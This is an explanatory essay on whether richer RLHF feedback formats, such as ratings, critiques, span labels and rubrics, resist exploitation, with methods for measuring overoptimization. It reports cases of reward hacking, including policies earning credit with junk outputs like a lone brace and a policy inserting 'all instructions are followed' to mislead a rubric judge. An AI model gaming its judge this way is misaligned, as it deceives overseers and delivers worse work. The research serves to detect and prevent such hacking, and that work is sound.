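# Whether richer feedback formats resist exploitation by the trained policy

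## Feedback formats, trained rewards and exploitation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences among responses and fit a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model writes new responses, the second scores them, and developers adjust the first so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model being trained is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The scoring model is the judge.

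People usually give feedback by reading two responses and picking the better one. A single choice carries very little information, so developers have turned to richer feedback formats: ratings, written critiques, labels on stretches of text, scores for each step of a solution, and rubrics. The extra detail could help a judge learn what people want, but it may not make the resulting reward harder to exploit. During training, the judge has to produce all those extra judgments by itself, thousands of times, and the policy can exploit its mistakes.

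### How judgments become a reward

People cannot read everything a policy writes in training, so the judge evaluates its responses instead. A single run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) produces 76,800 responses, even though the runs are small.

For comparisons, the standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain from a statistician's side. The judge gives each response a number r, and the recipe assumes that

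P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred 50% of the time, and a response that leads by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. Fitting the judge means finding scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the fit.

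Other feedback formats need different training methods, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) developed several on simulated control tasks in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. For ratings, they trained the judge to predict the rating itself, using squared error. They converted each correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. Developers can also skip this training and prompt a capable language model to act as judge. This costs far less than human annotation, but Liu and colleagues warn that the judge's own bias and overconfidence then distort the target. Either way, the feedback is converted into numbers, and any detail lost in the conversion has no effect on the policy.

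### One wrong answer in six formats

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school arithmetic against language-model judges without access to the answer key. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times larger than the policy, scored this answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

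The answer is real. The judgments in this table are invented, to show what an attentive annotator might record in each format.

| Format | Feedback on the answer | What a comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The other answer, which ends in 41, is better. | – |
| 1–7 rating | 3 | How good the answer is on a fixed scale |
| Critique | Peter's and Quincy's counts are right, but the last sum should come to 41. | The reason, and the repair |
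| Span label | "= 31 pictures" is false. | Where the error sits and what kind it is |
| Step score | Peter's count: 1. Quincy's count: 1. Total: 0. | Which parts of the work are sound |
| Rubric | Finds 8 for Peter (weight 2): met. Finds 28 for Quincy (weight 2): met. Gives a total of 41 (weight 6): not met. | Which requirements the answer meets, and how much each one matters |

If the better answer in a comparison has correct sums but is also longer and opens with a friendly sentence, the recorded choice is equally good evidence that the rater preferred correct sums, length or friendliness. Only many more comparisons can separate these explanations. A comparison can also produce a winner when both answers are wrong. A rating can put both near the bottom of the scale, but it doesn't record the rater's reasons either.

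A critique gives the reason for a judgment, but it is awkward to train on because a person or model still has to turn it into a score. Span labels are easier to convert. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark irrelevant, false and missing material in long answers, and trained one reward model for each kind of error. Annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one, and better than they agreed on comparisons. However, marking up one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers in all six pairings.

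Step scores resemble span labels, except that they cover the sound parts of a solution as well as the faulty ones. In training, they usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step rather than the whole solution.

Unlike feedback in the other formats, a rubric is normally written before the policy has produced the response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form as a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a language model marks as met or not met. The reward is roughly the share of the total weight that the response earns, here 4 out of 10. If the rubric's author had forgotten the criterion about the total, the same wrong answer would have received full marks. An annotator writing a critique of the response could still have noticed the incorrect sum.

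### Best-of-n and GRPO

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain one the judge badly overrates. If 1% of responses have a flaw that earns them a higher score than any honest answer, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed response, and the judge then selects one. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a larger n can make reward hacking worse when the judge is flawed.

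Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) changes the policy by comparing its responses with one another. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight, and the judge scores them all. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training losses, explains that the advantage is positive for a response above the group mean and negative for one below it. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because advantages are relative, an accepted response gets a larger one when fewer others in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, its advantage is about 2.5; if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On hard prompts, where honest attempts mostly fail, a worthless response that the judge wrongly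 accepts may be the only one accepted in its group, and the policy then moves sharply towards it. Lyu and colleagues trained on hard and easy problems separately and saw exploitation only on the hard ones.

Many training set-ups also penalise the policy for moving far from the model it started as. The penalty uses the KL distance, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same responses diverge. Wang and Lyu and colleagues all left this penalty out, so their results describe training without a common restraint on the policy.

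### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploitation

The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained to increase. The gold reward is a more trusted score that developers use to check the policy but not to train it. In Wang's experiments, the proxy comes from the judge's assessment of a solution, and the gold reward is whether the final number matches the answer key. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as the gold reward. They treat the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge but do not claim it is ground truth.

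Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong between the two. Write J₁(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

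The proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, so a policy change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

In Wang's runs against the weakest of the Qwen2.5 judges, the share of the larger policy's held-out answers that were accepted rose from 78% to 99% in 150 steps, while its accuracy dropped from 61% to 43%. Against the judge that passed the answer of 31, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy ended at 61%, where it began. The second case is not strictly a reversal, because accuracy did not fall, but the policy still earned a higher reward for no better work. Training the same policy on the answer key instead did raise its accuracy, by about five points. Exploitation in the broad sense covers both cases, since it means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the quality the reward stands for or leave it unchanged.

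Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a cleaning robot. Their example shows that a proxy reward covering every room with the wrong weights can be hackable when one that omits a room is not. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it safe, even though it still ignores the kitchen. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that rewards each with 1 is hackable even though it covers every room, because it ranks a clean attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above a clean kitchen (worth 3).

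They also prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards avoid every possible reversal only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. No realistic judge meets that standard, whatever the format of the feedback behind it. The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, because it counts reversals anywhere in the set, including places training may never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and counts an optimised policy as hacking when its true reward falls below the base policy's. This kind of definition is more useful for choosing a format, because the choice depends on how soon training reaches the judge's errors and how much quality it loses there.

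### Two expectations about detail

One expectation is that more detailed feedback leaves a policy fewer wrong rewards to exploit, because it rules out more of them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options. Each choice rules out the reward functions under which it would have been a bad one. For simple linear rewards, a comparison halves the set of candidate reward functions, while richer feedback, such as a demonstration, can leave fewer candidates. On the picture problem, a preference for the answer of 41 fits a reward for length or friendliness, while a label marking the 31 as false fits neither very well.

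There is also reason to expect the opposite, because more detailed feedback adds judgments that can be fooled. The argument from Jeon and colleagues concerns what a person's feedback reveals, but in training the feedback comes from a judge, and a judge that marks ten criteria has ten chances to err in the policy's favour. If each criterion is wrongly passed 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of responses that deserve no credit get some. Each error earns only part of the reward, which limits the damage, but the policy can benefit from several at once. Mahmoud and colleagues grant that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall score, but argue that the reward is still a proxy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which makes one of the stronger cases for detailed feedback, also reports that in initial experiments,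 models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers responded by adding an item to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly.

### Accuracy on fixed data and robustness in training

Developers normally test a judge on a fixed set of labelled responses, but the result does not reliably measure how well the judge will hold up against a policy. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed data (0.979 against 0.933), but in training on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one of three.

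The difference lay in responses that an ordinary test set hardly contains. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. The original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. Frequency matters because the policy can't be rewarded for a response it never samples. The untouched policy produced junk of this kind in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted the patterns through fine-tuning before training began. The experiment therefore shows which pattern a policy exploits first when it already produces several, but not how often an unprepared policy would find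 one.

Test accuracy also has some value. Across Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training tended to accept fewer wrong ones late in training (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14). The two findings are compatible. Wang tested the judges on the policies' own answers, and the exploits that emerged were mostly fluent wrong solutions, like the picture problem, so the test covered the kind of response that training later favoured. A test made of ordinary answers does not measure how a judge scores a lone brace.

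The general reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a test measures the judge's average error on one collection of responses, while training leads to responses where the error most favours the policy, including some outside that collection. Broader studies of reward models fit this account. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges built from a different model than the policy, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but fell behind when used for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n was probably the easier test because it only picks among responses the starting policy already writes.

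The checklist study found a similar gap in favour of the richer format. Its checklist judge was worse than specialised reward models at picking the preferred response on an earlier version of that benchmark (on reasoning, it scored 88.5 against 98.1 for the strongest rival), yet it was the only source of feedback that improved the policy on all five evaluations. This is good evidence that detailed feedback can teach a policy more, but weaker evidence that it resists exploitation, because the policy learned from a fixed set of response pairs and never got to try new responses against the judge over repeated rounds.

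## How added detail can constrain a policy or give it more to exploit

A correct judgment narrows down what people want, and a wrong one can reward the policy for nothing. Richer formats produce more of both.

### Feedback as a choice

Reward-rational choice, the theory of Jeon and colleagues, has two ingredients. One is the set of options C from which a person chose. In a comparison, these are the two responses on the screen, but often nobody lists them: someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it carry on. The other is a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into behaviour that a reward can score. Switching the robot off becomes a path on which it stands still from then on, and the words "Avoid the rug" become all the routes that stay off the rug. People then choose better options more often:

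P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

Here r is a candidate reward function and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. With two responses and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. As β approaches infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must earn at least as much reward as every other option in the set.

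The size of the set a person chooses from therefore matters. A comparison gives one inequality between rewards. Jeon and colleagues also sketch a format, close to a span label, in which a person picks the best segment of a robot's path. Picking one segment out of ten gives nine inequalities, and each can rule out a wrong reward, much as the label on the false total in the picture problem counted against rewards for length and friendliness.

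### How much ambiguity each format leaves

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared feedback formats by how much ambiguity each leaves about the reward. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the true reward picks feedback from which a learner can recover it. Their learner moves around small grid worlds, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal. They measured ambiguity as the volume of weightings that still fit the feedback.

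With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because a single demonstration implies that each action taken was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop gives just one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons provably leave strictly less ambiguity than the other three formats. Every inequality from those formats is itself a comparison between two paths, so a complete set of comparisons contains them all. It also contains comparisons between two bad paths, which a demonstration of the best path does not rank, and between paths with different starting points, which corrections never cover.

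On this account, the richer format's advantage is that each judgment supplies more information, though comparisons could eventually supply the same information and more. In one grid world, comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Language can vary in far more ways than a grid, so needing fewer judgments may help a great deal there, but the propositions don't cover ratings, critiques or rubrics.

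It also matters which part of the behavior the feedback addresses. In a grid with lava, the learner gained more information from randomly chosen emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons of two paths. People hit the stop just before the lava, the most important feature, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Span labels may have a similar advantage, since annotators put them on the errors.

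The case is stronger for formats that record how much better one response is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example, simplified here, in which a policy cannot tell three queries apart and must use one strategy on all of them. A brisk strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0, and a careful one is worth 0.8 each time. Comparisons record two wins for the brisk strategy and one for the careful strategy, although the careful one is worth more in total (2.4 against 2). If the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 per query, the comparisons would be the same, but the brisk strategy would be the right choice. No method that uses only comparisons can get both cases right, but a method that uses ratings can if raters apply the scale consistently.

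Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any starting model and training method, there is some objective on which the trained policy falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the model's number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not show how to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. The grid-world result is consistent with this because all paths there share a few known features, so enough comparisons determine the weights on those features. Zhao and colleagues instead let the value of a response vary freely from query to query.

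### Why a less ambiguous reward can still be exploited

All of these results concern a person who answers honestly and chooses according to the assumed formula, but real people depart from that formula. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a developer who treats praise as a fixed score will misinterpret it. They also warn that a wrong model of the person can produce a worse reward than one a designer would have written by hand.

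Even honest feedback rarely removes all ambiguity about the reward, and a policy can exploit the little that remains. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the learned reward also adds 0.01 for every extra sentence. The two rewards are almost identical on ordinary answers. But under the learned reward, a wrong answer with 101 extra sentences beats a correct one with none, and extra sentences are easy to write. Skalse and colleagues define a hackable reward by this kind of reversal. The damage an error does depends on how easily the policy can make it larger, which the volume of reward functions still consistent with the feedback does not measure.

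Training also moves the policy away from the responses that people judged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a broad class of feedback, a reward learned in one environment can take any value in another wherever actions have different consequences. Larian and colleagues likewise show that unlimited feedback in one grid can leave a reward ambiguous in a second. The parallel with language models is loose, because training changes the policy's responses and not the environment, but the judge must also score cases that the feedback did not settle.

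The largest gap between theory and practice is probably in the features. Larian and colleagues give the learner a correct list of what each path contains, but a language-model judge has to infer from the text whether a sum is right. Even an exact estimate of how much people value correct sums doesn't help if the judge marks a wrong sum as correct because it is stated confidently.

### Qualities that nobody scores

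Detail can also constrain a policy by changing where its effort goes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model from economics in which a worker divides limited effort among several tasks and the employer measures only some of them. If quality i has true weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it weight rᵢ, the policy behaves as if its weight were

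λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not,

where λ is the share of the policy's motivation that comes from the evaluation. Take two equally important qualities, only one of which the judge scores, with λ at 0.8 and the scored quality weighted correctly. The effective weights are 1 and 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 96% of its effort into the scored quality, when an even split would be best. Scoring the other quality at its proper weight restores the even split.

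This is a good argument for longer rubrics, and it explains why a rubric that rewards completeness and never mentions brevity tends to produce long answers. But the model assumes that an answer gets credit for a quality only when it has that quality. The attack-surface argument starts from the possibility that a judge is wrong about any of the things it scores. Wang and Huang themselves conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy would start producing work that is harder to evaluate, in which case adding more evaluation could become self-defeating. They analyze this only partially and do not prove it.

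### False credit and persuasive text

Each added criterion, label or step score is another place where the judge can give false credit. The policy can also influence the judge directly, because it writes the text the judge reads. He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a language model to check each response against a rubric. In early runs, the policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward.

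One remark of this kind can earn false credit on several criteria at once, so the judge's errors may be correlated. A judge that writes a critique before scoring may also repeat a misleading claim from the response in its critique, which can then affect the score.

He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One asked whether the response was free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other asked whether it was complete. They report that this fully addressed the problem and that the behaviour returned when they removed the criteria, though they give examples but no rates. Adding a criterion can therefore remove more false credit than it introduces, at least when developers already know what the policy is doing. This isn't evidence that rubrics are easier to fool than comparisons, since a judge choosing between two responses might believe the same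 remark.

### Averaging criteria or requiring all of them

The reward a policy can gain from a judging error depends on how the individual judgments are combined. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response meets six. The policy can raise its score by improving the response or by getting the judge to mark unmet criteria as met.

| Response | Average of the criteria | All ten required |
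|---|---|---|
| Meets six | 0.6 | 0 |
| Meets one more honestly | 0.7 | 0 |
| Meets six, and fools the judge on two others | 0.8 | 0 |
| Meets six, and fools the judge on the other four | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the average across the ten criteria, fooling the judge on two earns more than honestly improving on one. If all ten must pass, neither earns anything, and the policy has to fool the judge on all four missing criteria to gain. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each missing criterion, averaging gives some false credit to about 19% of responses that miss four, while requiring all ten gives it to about 6 in a million.

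However, the strict rule can leave the policy with little to learn from. A policy that meets each of ten criteria 60% of the time, independently, meets all ten in only 0.6% of its responses. In about 95% of groups of eight responses, every response then scores zero. GRPO relies on score differences within a group, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets would also reject about 40% of perfect responses.

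Requiring a response to pass every criterion also doesn't protect against a trick that works on all of them at once. If 1% of responses contained a remark that persuaded the judge to pass everything, more than 60% of the rewarded responses would have used the trick, because so few responses pass every criterion without it.

Developers can also require criteria to hold together in small groups and then add up the groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a formula for the incentive this creates. If pⱼ is the chance of meeting criterion j, and the chances are independent, then improving criterion i raises the expected reward at the rate

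(the group's share of the total weight) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

Under a plain weighted sum, satisfying a criterion adds its own share of the weight to the reward, whatever else the response gets wrong. In a group of three that is rewarded only when all three criteria hold, the gain depends on the other two. If those two each hold 90% of the time, independently, satisfying the third adds 81% of the group's weight on average. If they each hold 30% of the time, it adds 9%. The policy therefore gains little from satisfying an easy criterion while the others usually fail, and much more from satisfying the last one missing.

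The researchers tested this on medical questions with a small Qwen3 model. They measured appropriateness using physician-written criteria that were not used in training, though another language model applied them. The untrained model scored 54.1. Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria lowered that to 26.0, while the score on the kind of rubric used in training rose. Requiring groups of the same rubric criteria to be met together, with their wording unchanged, gave 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The way the judgments were combined therefore mattered a great deal but did not account for the whole loss.

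Some of the damage did not depend on the judge giving false credit. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward. Even when the judge is right that a response mentions something, the policy can use such easy points to make up for a wrong decision.

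Strictness also had drawbacks. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the batches that GRPO compared had identical rewards. Appropriateness was no worse than with several groups (36.9 against 36.8), but the policy covered somewhat less of what the ordinary rubrics required. Partial credit within each group did about as well as pass-or-fail, at 36.3. The benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together, and the all-or-nothing verdict may be unnecessary.

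He and colleagues found more support for a strict reward. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for a model rewarded for the fraction it met. However, the benchmark counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion, which favours the strict reward. The fractional reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns, scoring 64.4 against 56.4.

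### Observations that would support each argument

If added detail constrains the policy, a richer format should delay the drop in gold reward compared with a simpler format that uses the same judge model, prompts and annotation budget. This advantage should disappear if experimenters scramble the detail, for example by attaching each critique to the wrong response. Adding a criterion for a neglected quality should also improve that quality on a measure that doesn't use the training judge.

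If added detail mainly gives the policy more to exploit, false credit should increase during training, and increase faster as developers add judgments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a suitable measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. The trend matters more than the level because a judge that is equally lenient throughout training produces a high but steady fraction, while a rising fraction suggests that the policy is moving towards outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

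A fall in the gold reward alone does not show whether added detail constrains a policy or gives it more to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that quality could fall even when a strong judge applied the rubric. They blamed what the rubric left out, such as relevance and concision, which would be a reason to add detail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the fall to the weighted sum that combines the criteria. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the judge, only the criteria or only the rule for combining them. On science questions, changing the rule but not the wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while grouping the criteria and also rewriting them recovered 7.5.

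## How to measure overoptimization separately for each format

Finding out whether one format resists exploitation longer than another requires checking the policy's quality many times during optimization, for every format. Human ratings would make that very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They used its scores to pick the winner of each comparison, trained a smaller judge on those comparisons, and then optimized a policy against the smaller judge. Because the large model defined quality within the experiment, they could get a gold reward for any response the policy wrote.

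They studied only comparisons, but the same procedure can cover other formats:

1. Choose a gold reward, either a large reward model or a prompted language model.
2. Use it to label responses in every format under test.
3. Train one judge per format, starting from the same model and spending the same amount on labels.
4. Optimize the same starting policy against each judge.
5. Plot the gold reward against the KL distance from the starting policy.
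6. Compare how high the gold reward climbs, where it peaks and how steeply it then falls.

In the original experiments, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern for rubric rewards on tasks outside the training data.

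### Measuring KL distance

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to carry out step 4, because it needs no training and a formula gives the KL distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm.

Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n responses, u has probability density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

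Choosing the best of 10 responses gives a distance of 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Each further unit of distance takes nearly three times as many responses. To reach a distance of 8, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in all, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The pool gives results for every smaller number of responses too. Judges trained on different formats can all score the same pool, so no format benefits from a luckier set of responses.

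The formula assumes that no two responses tie, which is often false for ratings and rubrics. Suppose a judge can only pass or fail responses, and passes half of them. The best of 100 is then a random response that passed, so the KL distance is about 0.7, but the formula gives 3.6. The format would appear to withstand far more optimization than it faced. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a method that breaks most ties. Its judges scored responses from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

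In reinforcement learning, the experimenter has to estimate the KL distance from the probabilities that the trained and initial policies give to sampled responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, so they warn against using KL distance to compare the two methods. Each method therefore needs its own plot. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

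### Reading the curves

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward closely follows

gold = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and the starting policy scores 0.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" models the gold reward under best-of-n sampling as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). Beyond the peak, it drops by β times the square of the extra distance.

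The two coefficients roughly correspond to two kinds of judge error. If the judge's score were the true quality plus random noise, picking high scorers would partly mean picking lucky ones. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but for bell-shaped noise it would keep rising. This kind of error lowers α. The gold reward falls only if the judge's errors get worse as responses become less familiar, for example if the judge keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to errors like this. They found that β shrinks as the judge gets larger, so a fair comparison of formats needs judges of the same size.

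Take two invented formats, A with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and B with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16.

| d | KL distance | Responses per prompt (n) | Gold, format A | Gold, format B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Both formats peak at a gold reward of 1.0, so comparing only the best policy from each would show no difference. Format A is the better choice for a developer who samples a few dozen responses and stops. Format B is safer for a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed, because at d = 3 its gold reward has fallen by only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for format A.

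For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, gold = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate judge. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The measured peak and fall are therefore better evidence about a format than the exact formula, which is especially weak evidence beyond the distances the experiment reached.

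### Matching the cost of labels

More labels make any judge harder to overoptimize, so a format can look robust simply because it had more data. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much this matters for comparisons. In their model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of gold rewards among responses, K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting policy helps only until the information in the labels runs out.

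They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest judge, the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M almost exactly (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). A straight line in M fitted much worse (0.571). The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

Under their rule, the KL distance should grow in step with log(pM), so doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 to the distance the data can support. Wu and colleagues recorded a rate of six comparisons for each marked-up answer. At that rate, an experimenter who collected the same number of labels in both formats would have only a sixth of the comparisons that the same money would buy. By the rule, the missing comparisons would add about 1.8 to the KL distance, which is most of the gap between the peaks of formats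 A and B (4 and 6.25).

Matching formats by cost can also disadvantage an expensive format if the budget is small. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If span labels had a similar threshold, a budget that paid for 6,000 comparisons would buy only 1,000 marked answers, and the test would show only that 1,000 was too few. Repeating the experiment at several budgets is safer. Labels supplied by a model should still be priced by the time people would have taken, since the aim is to predict what a human annotation budget would buy.

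Labels that cost the same can carry different amounts of information, and the richer format does not always carry more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) collected five-point ratings and direct comparisons for the same pairs of responses. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a comparison can pick up a difference that is too small for the rating scale.

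### Producing labels from a gold judge

The simplest way to produce labels in several formats is to calculate them all from one gold score per response. The response with the higher score wins the comparison, and the range a score falls in sets the rating. The formats then differ only in how much of the score they reveal. This leaves out differences in how people use each format, such as a rater's reluctance to give the lowest mark. The method also can't produce a critique or a span label, because a single score doesn't show where an error is.

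Alternatively, the experimenter can prompt a language model for each kind of label separately, but the model's accuracy then varies with the format. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that adding irrelevant but appealing features to weaker responses reversed about 35% of a model's pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of its absolute scores. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, models agreed with human preferences up to 18 percentage points more often when they graded two responses side by side than when they graded each alone. A format could therefore do best in the experiment because the gold model labels more accurately in that format. Comparing the gold model's labels with a few hundred human labels in each format would reveal this before training starts.

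Judges trained on different formats also score on different scales. Since comparisons determine only the differences between scores, Gao and colleagues shifted every judge's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard spread and recalibrated the judges. Plotting the same gold reward for every format avoids most of the problem, but scale can still affect training, because the same KL penalty restrains the policy more when the judge's scores cover a narrow range.

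Even with these adjustments, simulated labels are not human labels. People sometimes reward what merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their procedure measures the gap between the judge and the gold model, and they acknowledge that it misses any gap between the gold model and what people want. That omission matters a lot for comparing formats, because one of the main arguments for critiques and span labels is that they make annotators look more closely.

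### One gold judge, a panel or human readers

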